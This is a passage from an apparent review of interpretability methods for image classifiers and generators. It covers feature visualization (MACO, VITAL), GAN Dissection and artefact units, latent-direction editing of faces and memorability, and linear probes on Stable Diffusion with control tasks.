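For any value of a, the activation is lowest, at 0, when both pixels are black and highest, at 1, when both are white, so the optimised images are the same for every such unit. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the activation is a, which could be 0.9 or 0.1.

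With only one pixel, the two known points fix a straight line, so the user can predict the activation for any picture. Only this case and a constant function guarantee exact prediction among those on the researchers' list. If the user knows that the activation can change only slowly as the picture changes, they can also reliably answer the easier question about maximum or minimum.

The theorems are consistent with the experiments with people. They concern the worst case over all possible pictures, nearly all of which are noise, and assume a user who has one picture for each extreme. Borowski's participants had up to nine, knew what photographs look like, and did better than chance. So optimised images can help on average, but a user can't tell from the images alone whether they mislead about a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using them to explore a network, not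 to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always together with other methods.

### Who makes the pictures recognisable?

Critics from the humanities have raised a more basic objection. They argue that the recognisable part of an optimised image comes from the constraints researchers add to suppress noise, and that the easier a picture is to read, the less it reflects how the network represents the world. A penalty on fine detail adds visible structure. A learned generator adds whole, separate objects, although the network may spread its representation of an object over many units that also help detect other things. They conclude that an optimised image is an illustration made for human eyes, and we shouldn't treat it as a direct record of what the network has learned.

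This is a strong argument against learned generators, but a less convincing reason to prefer the noise that an unrestricted search produces. That noise is unlike anything a classifier processes in ordinary use, so it is an odd standard for judging how the classifier handles photographs. The constrained pictures also contain information about the unit, since Borowski's participants did better with them than with no pictures.

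Olah's group never claimed in *Feature Visualization* that optimised images were sufficient, which partly answers all these criticisms. But the experiments do undermine their narrower claim that optimised images separate causes from things that merely accompany them.

### New constraints: MACO and VITAL

Other researchers responded by changing how the pictures are made. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the 2017 method fails on newer, deeper classifiers. Its pictures for a vision transformer had far more fine detail than photographs have.

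Their method, MACO, also works on the waves that add up to a picture. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = arg max L(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, F⁻¹ adds up the waves to form a picture, and L is the response to be maximised, averaged over random crops and added noise. The search can't fill the picture with fine-grained noise, because the fine waves are never stronger than in an average photograph. Fel's team chose to vary the phases because people rely on phase much more than on magnitude to recognise objects.

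Fel and colleagues repeated the test with covered photographs on 174 people, using output units of three classifiers. People who saw MACO's pictures made significantly more correct choices than people who saw pictures from the 2017 method. The older pictures were not significantly better than no pictures. No group saw ordinary photographs, the baseline that won in 2020, so we don't know whether MACO would have beaten them. They also caution that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a classifier relies on something that photographs rarely contain, a picture may have to look unnatural to show it.

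*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for a picture whose activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of about 50 reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The references are random photographs from a class or, for a unit inside the network, the small patches of photographs that excite it most. For each channel, the program sorts the activations of the picture and of each reference by size, averages the references' sorted lists, and penalises the squared differences between that average and the picture's list. Sorting discards the positions, so an eye may appear anywhere. But if the references strongly excite an eye channel in only two places, a picture covered in forty eyes gets a large penalty.

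For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit being visualised. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that responds to birds' beaks might be full of grass, because birds often stand on grass.

Fifty-eight people took part in the main study, which had three parts:

- They rated pictures for ten classes from 1 to 5 by how well each matched the name of its class. VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods.
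- They rated pictures for ten inner units by how well each matched photographs that excite the unit. VITAL's advantage over MACO was of a similar size.
- They described nine pictures in their own words, and a language program scored how close each description came to the hidden class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than that of its rivals. Even its weakest pictures, at the 5% mark, scored close to 0.5, against 0.25 for the others.

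People clearly find these pictures easier to recognise, but that doesn't make them more faithful. In the second part, participants judged how closely a picture resembled the photographs that most strongly activate a unit, which VITAL's pictures are built to resemble. In the other two parts, the correct answer was the name of a class, so a typical photograph of an espresso would score well even if the classifier relied only on the rim of the cup.

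A smaller study of 42 people came closer to testing prediction because it followed the design with covered photographs. For inner units, participants were right in 95% of trials with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. Zimmermann's participants were right in only 67% of trials with the 2017 method, so the new trials, which covered nine inner units of another classifier, were probably much easier. The results include no group shown ordinary photographs. This matters more for VITAL than for MACO, because anyone who can run VITAL already has 50 relevant photographs and could look at those instead.

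In one of their own checks, the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set and left the classifier unchanged. The classifier still assigned 99.9% of the resulting pictures to the intended class, but CLIP, a separate image-recognition model, recognised only 47% of them, down from 67%. Much of what makes VITAL's pictures recognisable therefore comes from the choice of photographs, as the humanities critics would expect. If most photographs of dumbbells include an arm, VITAL may well draw the arm whether or not the classifier relies on it.

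The weighting by contribution could help with this, but VITAL normally leaves it out for whole classes. When Görgün and colleagues included it for a class of mushroom, the picture showed only the cap and the colour of its spores. They acknowledge a trade-off between making a picture easy to interpret and keeping it faithful to the classifier's reasoning.

The theorems about maxima don't apply directly to VITAL, since it doesn't search for a maximum, but nobody has proved a guarantee to replace them. VITAL would probably do well on the layer-by-layer check, but we would learn little from a good score, because VITAL is designed to make the activations in those layers similar.

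### What carries over to generators

The percentages and layer-by-layer scores come from particular classifiers, so we can't use them to judge how well a person could predict the behaviour of a generator's units. The mathematical argument is more general and applies to GANs too, because a GAN unit is a function of the latent code, and we can't work out how it responds to other codes just from knowing which one activates it most.

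The checks could be adapted to image generators. The counterpart of Borowski's photographs would be ordinary pictures that the generator produced while a unit was highly active, and any more elaborate visualisation should do better than these. Researchers could also compare the activations behind optimised and ordinary pictures at each layer and, in a diffusion model, at each denoising step, to see whether the search had pushed the activations beyond their normal range.

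The test with covered photographs has no direct equivalent for image generators, because their input is a list of random numbers, which contains no objects to cover. But a researcher can test the same kind of understanding more directly by asking people what will disappear from the picture when a unit is switched off, then switching it off and looking at the result.

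## A segmentation model labels the units of a generator, 2018–2020

In 2018, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model to identify what a unit contributes to a generator's pictures. This let them predict what would disappear when the unit was turned off, and they used the same model to check the new picture. They studied generators called Progressive GANs, which start with a 4 by 4 grid and enlarge it in stages to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Each was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

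The GAN Dissection method first searches for units that are active where a particular object appears. It then switches sets of units off and on to test whether they affect the object.

### Matching units to objects

In the layer most of the experiments use, each of the 512 units produces an 8-by-8 grid of numbers. A program enlarges this grid to the size of the picture and marks every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. The segmentation model separately marks the pixels that belong to each object class, such as "tree". It recognizes 336 classes, along with some parts and materials.

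The *intersection over union*, or IoU, measures how well the two sets of marks agree. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the unit's map covers 300 pixels, the tree mask covers 400, and 180 pixels are in both. Together they cover 300 + 400 − 180 = 520 pixels, so the IoU is 180/520, or about 0.35. The score ranges from 0, when the masks share no pixels, to 1, when they are identical.

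For a unit u and a class c, the score over many generated pictures is

IoU(u, c) = E|m_u ∧ s_c(x)| / E|m_u ∨ s_c(x)|

Here m_u is the unit's map, s_c(x) is the segmentation model's mask for the picture x, and E is an average over pictures. The symbol ∧ keeps the pixels in both masks and ∨ keeps those in either. Each unit gets the name of the class with the highest score.

The label can depend on the threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a paper on the parent method for classifiers, gives the example of two units that picked out paintings and horses at a strict threshold but both responded to the colour brown at a looser one. For generators, Bau and colleagues' program sets the threshold for each pair of unit and class to the value that maximises I/H, where I is the information that the map and the mask share, and H is the total information in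 the two together.

The score of 0.35 in the example would be high in practice. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matched sofas with 0.29. An 8-by-8 grid is too coarse to follow the outline of a chair, so a score near 1 is unrealistic. The tables that matched the dining-room unit differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, which suggests that the unit does not correspond to one fixed pattern of pixels.

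Many units often matched the same object class. In one layer of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. Other units matched parts of objects, such as the separate units for people's heads and bodies in the conference-room generator.

The type of match also depended on the layer. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects. Layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards most matches were with materials, edges and colours. This is consistent with the generator forming a rough layout before the surfaces, though correlations can't confirm that order.

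### Measuring the effect of a set of units

Because an object usually depends on several units, Bau and colleagues intervened on sets of them. As before, f(0, r_rest) is the picture with the chosen units off, and f(k, r_rest) is the picture with them forced to a high value. For trees, k is the units' average activation at places where trees appear. The *average causal effect* of a set U on a class c is the difference in how much of the class the segmentation model finds:

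δ(U → c) = E[s_c(f(k, r_rest))] − E[s_c(f(0, r_rest))]

The researchers average over latent codes and positions in the picture, then divide by the share of pixels that the class normally occupies, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, but 30% with the units forced on and 4% with them off. The effect is then (0.30 − 0.04)/0.10 = 2.6.

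It remains to find the best set. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. The researchers instead give every unit a dial α between 0 and 1, which allows partial interventions:

- switching off: f((1 − α) r)
- switching on: f(α k + (1 − α) r)

At α = 0 a unit keeps its ordinary activation, and at α = 1 it gets the full intervention. Each unit's α starts in proportion to its IoU with the class. Gradient descent then adjusts all the α values together to minimise −δ + λ‖α‖, where the second term penalises the use of many units. The researchers keep the 20 units with the highest final values.

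For trees, the sets found this way had a stronger effect than sets of the units with the highest IoU, so the units that best match an object are not always the ones that do most to produce it.

### Windows, chairs and doors

In the conference-room generator, switching off one set of 20 units removed most of the people, another set most of the curtains, and a third most of the windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

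Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how optional the generator has learned each object to be. A conference room has chairs almost by definition, and modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows. That is plausible, but the researchers may instead have switched off too few units. They switched off 20 in every case, and a generator may use far more for its chairs, as the 65 sofa units suggest. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to keep removing chair units until the chairs disappeared, and check how much of the room was left.

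The researchers also forced units on, setting 20 door units in the church generator to the same high values at one position in the grid. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, angle and material suited the wall. It worked especially well where there was already a window. It produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

So later layers combine the units' signal with the surroundings, and the units do not simply paste in a stored picture of a door. When the researchers followed the change through those layers, it grew until layer 12 and had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not say why a door cannot go in the sky, or how the later layers suppress the signal.

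The finished picture is not enough to establish that the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky. Door activations surrounded by sky activations may never occur when the generator runs normally, so the later layers may never have learned to do anything with them. The picture would look the same if those layers had learned to suppress such activations.

The units were useful for editing even without an answer. Bau and colleagues' demonstration program, GAN Paint, let users draw and erase objects such as trees and doors with a brush connected to the generator's units.

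### Artefact units

Some units contributed to smears and other faults, known as artefacts. To find them, a person looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious faults. Bau and colleagues then switched off those 20 units.

They measured the result with the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of photographs. Both sets go through Inception, an image classifier, and a program records the activations of one of its layers. It summarises each set by the average activations μ and by a table Σ of how the activations vary together:

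FID = ‖μ_g − μ_p‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_p − 2(Σ_g Σ_p)^{1/2})

The subscript g stands for the generated pictures and p for the photographs, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. A lower distance means that Inception's activations for the two sets have more similar statistics.

Turning off the 20 artefact units reduced the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random units gave 43.17. People who compared the altered pictures with the originals preferred the altered ones 72.4% of the time when the artefact units were off, and 49.9% of the time when random units were off.

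This is some of the best evidence in the 2018 work because it doesn't depend on the segmentation model. A person chose the units, and other people judged the result. The control with random units also rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would have helped.

A stricter control would have used equally active units without visible faults. The researchers measured FID on pictures that strongly activated the artefact units, so a random unit was probably less active in those pictures and turning it off made less difference. The drop to 27.14 also applies only to these pictures, which were the most likely to have the fault, and not to the generator's average output.

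Bau and colleagues also tried to automate the search. For each unit, they calculated the FID of the 10,000 pictures, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the list that a person had drawn up.

Later work found this automatic version less reliable. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested it on three Progressive GANs, using 1,000 pictures per generator that people had labelled as faulty. They compared it with their own method, which trains a classifier to recognise faulty pictures, finds the region that most affects the classifier's decision, and selects the units whose maps have the highest IoU with that region. The table gives the FID after each intervention (lower is better).

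| Units switched off | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Chosen by overlap with faulty regions | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |

Choosing units by FID helped with churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, even worse than choosing units at random did. One reason is that a unit can have a high FID without causing a fault. For example, the unit with the fifth-worst score in one layer of the church generator was most active in natural-looking pictures. Pictures that all contain the same ordinary thing will also differ statistically from a varied set of photographs.

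Tousi and colleagues also found that several units often share one type of fault, so removing only some of them leaves the fault in place. Removing more units damages the trees and buildings. A gentler version of their method, which weakens units over several layers, lowered the church score to 23.96, but in some face pictures it removed the person's glasses instead of repairing the background.

In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) looked for artefact units without using a second network. They searched for neurons that are active for only a narrow range of latent codes. Suppressing the units with the most such neurons improved a measure of realism in five of seven generators. The measure worsened in the church and bedroom generators, where some artefacts were severe, and the researchers concluded that switching units off may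 not be enough there.

### What a generator leaves out

Studying active units can't reveal objects that the generator never draws. To find these gaps, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) ran the segmentation model on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs, and compared how many pixels each object class covered.

They summarised the differences with the FID formula, using the pixel counts for each class in place of Inception's activations. For three bedroom generators, from the oldest design to the newest, the distances were 428.4, 85.2 and 22.6. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so even the best generator's gap was well above the noise. The counts for individual classes are more informative than the overall distance. StyleGAN, the newest generator, drew about the right amount of bed and curtain but too few doors,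 wardrobes and people.

If the segmentation model detects few people in the generated pictures, the generator may be leaving them out, or it may be drawing them so badly that the segmentation model misses them. To find out which, the researchers used photographs of scenes with people in them and looked for the closest picture to each that the generator could produce.

Searching directly for a latent code z failed, because a generator of 15 layers is too hard to run in reverse. The researchers therefore split the generator into early layers and late layers, G_f, and searched for an activation r between the two:

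r* = arg min ℓ(G_f(r), x)

where x is the photograph and ℓ measures the difference between two pictures. A trained network supplied the first guess, and a penalty kept r close to activations that the early layers could produce. Every picture the whole generator can make is also one that the late layers can make from some r. If no r gives a picture of a person, no latent code can either.

The church generator's reconstructions omitted large human figures and the parallel bars of fences, with plausible scenery in their place rather than smeared shapes. The generator could therefore make convincing pictures while leaving out whole classes of object, and a person looking only at its output might never notice.

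The claim in the paper's title that a generator "cannot" draw something depends on the quality of the search. Bau and colleagues tested the search on pictures the generator had made, and recovered them with an accuracy above 99%. That is good evidence that the search works for typical output, but weaker evidence that it works for something the generator draws once in a million pictures, which the test probably did not include. The researchers also could not explain why the church generator left out people but drew fountains, which are rarer in the photographs.

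### The same method on a classifier and a generator

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a single version of the method to both a classifier and generators. The classifier, VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. The main generator they compared it with draws kitchens. This time the program marked only the positions where a unit's value was in the top 1% of its values over all pictures, and counted an IoU above 0.04 as a match.

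In the classifier, units that matched objects were most common in the last convolutional layer, where they covered 51 object classes. In the kitchen generator, units that matched objects and parts were most common in the fifth of 15 layers. This difference fits the fact that the two networks work in opposite directions. The generator had more units for parts (41) than for whole objects (19).

The interventions also measured different things. In the classifier, the researchers switched off units and measured how well it could still tell one type of scene from all the others, a test on which guessing scores 50%. Switching off the four most important units for ski resorts, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. With 20 units off, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types hardly changed. The classifier therefore relied on a few units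 to recognise a ski resort, but the experiment did not test how a network generates an image of one.

The researchers returned to the generator of church images and switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. Walls and windows appeared where trees had covered part of a church.

Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had already computed details of the building behind the tree. It may have, but the new picture alone can't prove it, because the later layers might have filled the gap with a likely piece of wall only after the intervention. A probe that could predict the hidden windows from the original activations would be better evidence.

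Almost half the tree pixels also remained, so other units must contribute to trees. Similarly, in the kitchen generator, one unit was usually more active in pictures with large windows, and its activation alone predicted them correctly 78.2% of the time, but the generator also drew large windows when the unit was inactive. The label "window unit" fairly describes what the unit tends to accompany, but doesn't fully explain how the generator makes windows. Difficulties like this are one reason researchers later turned from single units to the features of sparse autoencoders.

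### How far to trust the labels

The most obvious objection is that the threshold for a match is low. In 2018, a unit needed an IoU above 0.05 and had to agree with the mask on more than 75% of all pixels. Suppose a class covers a tenth of the picture and a unit's map covers a random tenth. They will share about 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053, and they will agree on 82% of the pixels. An unrelated unit could therefore pass both tests, and with hundreds of classes, some accidental matches are likely.

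The philosophical paper *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) similarly criticizes the 0.04 threshold for classifiers and notes that even the best units in the original work reached only about 0.3. The criticism is fair, but the raw numbers can mislead. When a program marks only the top 1% of a unit's values, a class that covers a tenth of the pixels can't score above 0.1, even if every marked pixel is inside it. A random map would score about 0.009, so 0.04 is well above chance for such a class.

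A fixed cut-off is therefore a poor way to decide what counts as a match. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) instead proposes a statistical test of whether a unit's activations differ between pictures with and without the concept. This would screen out chance matches, though a weak association can still pass if there are enough pictures.

IoU has held up reasonably well as a score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 scores for labels on vision and language models, and checked whether each score dropped when they made a correct label too narrow or too broad. IoU was one of only five that passed. For a unit that responds to cats and dogs, "pet" gets a higher IoU than either "dog" or "animal". Passing is a minimum requirement, and an IoU of 0.05 still isn't a good match.

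In 2018, Bau and colleagues also compared the segmentation model's labels with people's. For each of 512 units in the living-room generator, workers described the highlighted patches in the pictures that most activated the unit. For 201 units, at least half of the workers used the same word. The segmentation model had a confident label for 154 of these units, which matched the workers' word in 104 cases. Most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group of people then rated the 154 labels, and for 149 of them, most raters accepted the label.

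These ratings show that the labels are not mostly accidents, at least for units that people find easy to describe. The other 311 units had no agreed human description to compare with. The raters also looked only at the pictures with the highest activations, and Oikarinen and colleagues show that this kind of check can't detect a label that is too broad. For example, if a unit responds only to pets, the label "animal" still fits every picture the raters see.

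One of the five rejected labels shows how much the choice of pictures matters. People who saw the 20 most activating pictures called a unit "sofa", while the program, which used 1,000 pictures, called it "ceiling". The people were right about the pictures that activated the unit most, but the program had found that the unit was more often active on ceilings.

For 47 units, people agreed on a word but the segmentation model gave no confident label, in some cases because its vocabulary had no suitable class. One unit, for example, was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, which no object class covers. Later systems write labels as free text instead of choosing from a fixed list.

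The segmentation model had also learned from real photographs, and even on those its average IoU for objects was only 23.4%, as Bau and colleagues reported in 2020. It made more mistakes on distorted pictures. In images from an older bedroom generator, it labeled parts of malformed rooms as "sky", "ground" and "building". The researchers could remove many of these false labels by ignoring units with a high FID, but this also means that the method works least well on the generators that most need explaining.

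That leaves the risk that a model used both to label the units and to judge the results will repeat its own mistakes, such as mistaking hedges for trees. The search for the best 20 units adds to the risk, because it selects whichever units most change the segmentation model's output. But the search can adjust only 512 values, so it has far fewer ways to exploit errors than a search over pixels. The human ratings make a gross mistake in the labels unlikely, and anyone can see in the published pictures that trees have gone and doors have appeared. However, people rated only the labels, and the random-unit control was used only for artefacts, so the exact figures for the interventions on trees, windows and doors still depend on one segmentation model.

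## Classifiers and probes read a generator's hidden state, 2019–2026

A segmentation model can mark the trees in a picture, but attributes such as a face's age or expression have no outline. To study these, researchers turned to classifiers, which give a whole picture a label or a score. Some run the classifier on the generator's finished pictures and relate its scores to the latent codes. Others train a probe on the generator's activations, which can reveal something about a picture before the generator finishes it.

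### A plane between young and old faces

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, studied two face generators, a Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. They interpreted these with a classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. The classifier scored 500,000 generated faces for age, gender, smile, glasses and head direction.

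For each attribute, the researchers kept the 10,000 highest-scoring faces and the 10,000 lowest-scoring. They took the latent codes of 70% of these faces and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups, with old faces on one side and young faces on the other, for example. Each code has 512 numbers, so the boundary is a plane in 512 dimensions, and it divides that space the way a straight line divides a sheet of paper.

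Let n be the direction at right angles to the plane, with length 1. The number nᵀz, a weighted sum of the entries of the code z, is then the distance from the code to the plane, positive on one side and negative on the other. The method assumes that the classifier's score f for the picture g(z) grows in proportion to this distance:

f(g(z)) = λ nᵀz

where λ is a positive constant. To make a face look older, the researchers move its code along n:

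z_edit = z + αn

which should raise the score by λα.

The planes correctly classified at least 95.6% of the clear cases held back from fitting. On the other 480,000 faces, which include all the ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for head direction. Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. Glasses are very rare in the Progressive GAN's faces, so always answering "no glasses" might be more accurate than using the plane, which was right 80.1% of the time.

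The edits are better evidence, because moving a code across the plane changed the attribute. Heads turned gradually even though the plane had been fitted to only two labels, left and right. The researchers also labelled 4,000 faulty pictures by hand, fitted a plane for quality, and repaired some faces by moving their codes. A face no longer looked like the same person when its code was more than about five units from a plane, a distance random codes almost never reach. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a longer paper, examines in more detail how the edits affect identity.

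These edits show how the generator's input affects its output. They don't show what the layers in between compute.

### Why ageing a face adds glasses

Suppose a latent code has only two numbers. The direction for glasses is n_g = (1, 0) and the direction for age is n_a = (0.6, 0.8). A face with the code (−0.5, 0.2) has a glasses score of −0.5 and an age score of 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.14, so it is young and has no glasses. Moving one unit along n_a gives the code (0.1, 1.0). The age score rises to 0.86, well on the old side, but the glasses score rises too, to 0.1, so the face now has glasses.

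This happens because the two directions overlap, by n_aᵀn_g = 0.6. In the Progressive GAN, the overlap was 0.38 between age and glasses, 0.49 between age and gender, and 0.52 between gender and glasses. The remedy is to subtract the shared part, or *projection*:

n_a′ = n_a − (n_aᵀn_g) n_g

In the example, this gives (0, 0.8). Adding it to the original code gives (−0.5, 1.0), which scores 0.5 for age and still scores −0.5 for glasses, so the face is old and has no glasses. The age score has risen by 0.64 instead of 1, so ageing the face by the same amount requires a longer move. With this correction, Shen and colleagues could add glasses to the Progressive GAN's faces without changing their age or gender.

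StyleGAN first converts the latent code into a second list of numbers, w, and the correction failed on w. The directions for age and glasses in w are almost at right angles, so there is almost nothing to subtract, yet moving along the age direction still adds glasses. Under the proportional rule, a move at right angles to the glasses direction shouldn't affect glasses, so the plane must miss something that makes StyleGAN draw them. The researchers suggest that StyleGAN learned age and glasses as a single style because they often occurred together in its training photographs.

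They also attribute the overlap in the Progressive GAN to the photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.35 between the age and glasses scores across the generated faces, close to the overlap of 0.38 between the directions. But both figures depend on the same classifier. If it had learned to treat glasses as a sign of age, it would give young faces with glasses high age scores. The age plane would then tilt towards glasses and the correlation would rise, even if the generator handled the two attributes separately. The generator also learned from CelebA photographs, so it may well share the classifier's associations. Having people judge the ages of a sample of faces, with and without glasses, would help separate the two explanations.

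### A scorer's gradient supplies the direction

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, find a direction without labels or a plane. Their generator is BigGAN, which draws a requested class of object, y, from a latent code z. A second network, MemNet, looks at the picture and predicts how memorable it is. The method learns one direction θ for all pictures by minimising

E[(A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α))²]

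where G is the generator, A is MemNet's score and α is the desired change. If a picture of a cheeseburger scores 0.70 and α is 0.1, the target is 0.80. If the moved code gives a picture that scores 0.76, the squared error is 0.0016. The gradient reaches θ through both fixed networks, as in the 2016 method of Nguyen's group, but here the result is a direction that applies to any code.

As α rises, the main object gets larger, rounder and more central, and the picture becomes brighter, more colourful, redder and less cluttered. Goetschalckx and colleagues treat these changes as evidence of what MemNet has learned about memorability, and the review *Memorability* (2021) also uses them to describe MemNet. The subject model is therefore mainly MemNet, the scorer, and the generator is used to study it. But the changes also show that BigGAN's latent space contains a single direction that alters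 size, position and colour across many object classes.

The researchers then tested the pictures on people, who watched a stream of images and pressed a key when one repeated. The odds of recognising a repeat rose by about 21% for each increase of 0.1 in α, so moving a picture along the direction did make it easier for people to remember.

Larger and brighter objects were clearly easier to remember, but redness had only a marginal association with memory, and simplicity had no detectable one. MemNet may give red, uncluttered pictures higher scores even though people don't remember them better. If so, part of the explanation applies to MemNet but not to people. The traits vary together, so these figures can't confirm this. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers learned a new direction from a scorer that measures only object size. Enlarging the object made pictures more memorable, but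 shrinking it made little difference.

### Depth in Stable Diffusion

To find out when a diffusion model settles the layout of a scene, researchers train probes on its activations at each denoising step, because a classifier that looks only at finished pictures can't show this. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained such probes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from images without depth information. They asked whether its activations nevertheless encode which parts of a scene are near and which belong to the main object.

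The researchers generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps. They used two existing networks to label them. TRACER outlined the most prominent object, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel. They discarded unsuitable pictures, including visibly corrupted ones and any in which TRACER found no object. That left 246 pictures for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

They trained a separate pair of probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step. A self-attention layer lets every position in the grid draw on all the others. The probes are linear, so they compute only weighted sums of the layer's 320 to 1,280 activation values at each position. A program then enlarges the map to the size of the picture.

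The researchers scored the object masks with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two masks' pixel counts. A Dice of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.74. They scored depth with the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Activations the probe reads | Object (Dice), step 5 | Object (Dice), step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
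|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

A probe could recover the object's outline as early as the second step, when a person sees almost nothing but noise in the decoded picture. TRACER couldn't find the object in these noisy pictures. The probe showed a hotel room's layout at step 5, but MiDaS couldn't recover the room's depth until step 11. This comparison is somewhat unfair because TRACER and MiDaS were built for clean photographs. The autoencoder is a better baseline because the researchers trained probes on its activations too, though it also wasn't designed for noisy latents.

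Chen and colleagues tested whether the generator uses this information by shifting the object's mask 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically in a 512-pixel-wide picture. They then used the probe's gradient to change the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, and let the generator continue. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. They edited layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps for the object, and all the self-attention layers during the first three steps for depth.

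Across 1,855 edits, the median Dice score between the object in the new picture and the shifted mask was 0.69. The object in the original picture scored 0.46, because a large object still overlaps with its shifted outline. For depth, the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63. Both comparisons are with unedited pictures rather than equally large random edits, but a random edit would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. The results are good evidence that the generator uses the directions the probes found, at least early in denoising. TRACER and MiDaS supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the exact figures depend on their accuracy.

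### When a probe does the work itself

A probe can score well because it has learned the task from its own training examples, with little help from the subject model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this on ELMo, a language model. Their probes predicted whether each word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

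selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

An untrained network, like the randomised version of Stable Diffusion, tests whether the information comes from the subject model's training. Even random layers pass on some of their input, and a probe may be able to use it. With a linear probe for parts of speech, an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Their selectivity differed more, at 31.4 points for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Without that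 measure, the second layer would seem to have learned hardly anything about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks, which assign random labels to words, as a baseline for probes, but success on these tasks doesn't come entirely from the probe. Each label depends on the word, and a subject model's activations usually make it easy to tell words apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on the random labels, which made it look the least selective, although other evidence suggested otherwise.

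For pictures, the control needs to account for position, because the main object is usually near the centre and the ground at the bottom is usually close to the viewer. A probe could therefore do fairly well from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling the correct labels among examples at the same position. Researchers could do the same with depth by swapping the labels at each grid point between pictures. A probe that relied only on position would then score about the same on the real and shuffled labels. The low score for the randomised Stable Diffusion makes this shortcut an unlikely explanation of Chen's results, but a shuffled control would test it directly.

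### Readable information that changes nothing

Neither control can establish that a generator uses the information a probe reads. In Chen's experiment, for example, the probes located the object most accurately at the end of denoising, but editing the activations in later steps couldn't effectively move it. By then the latent passed from step to step probably already contains the layout, so the activations encode the object's position but don't determine it.

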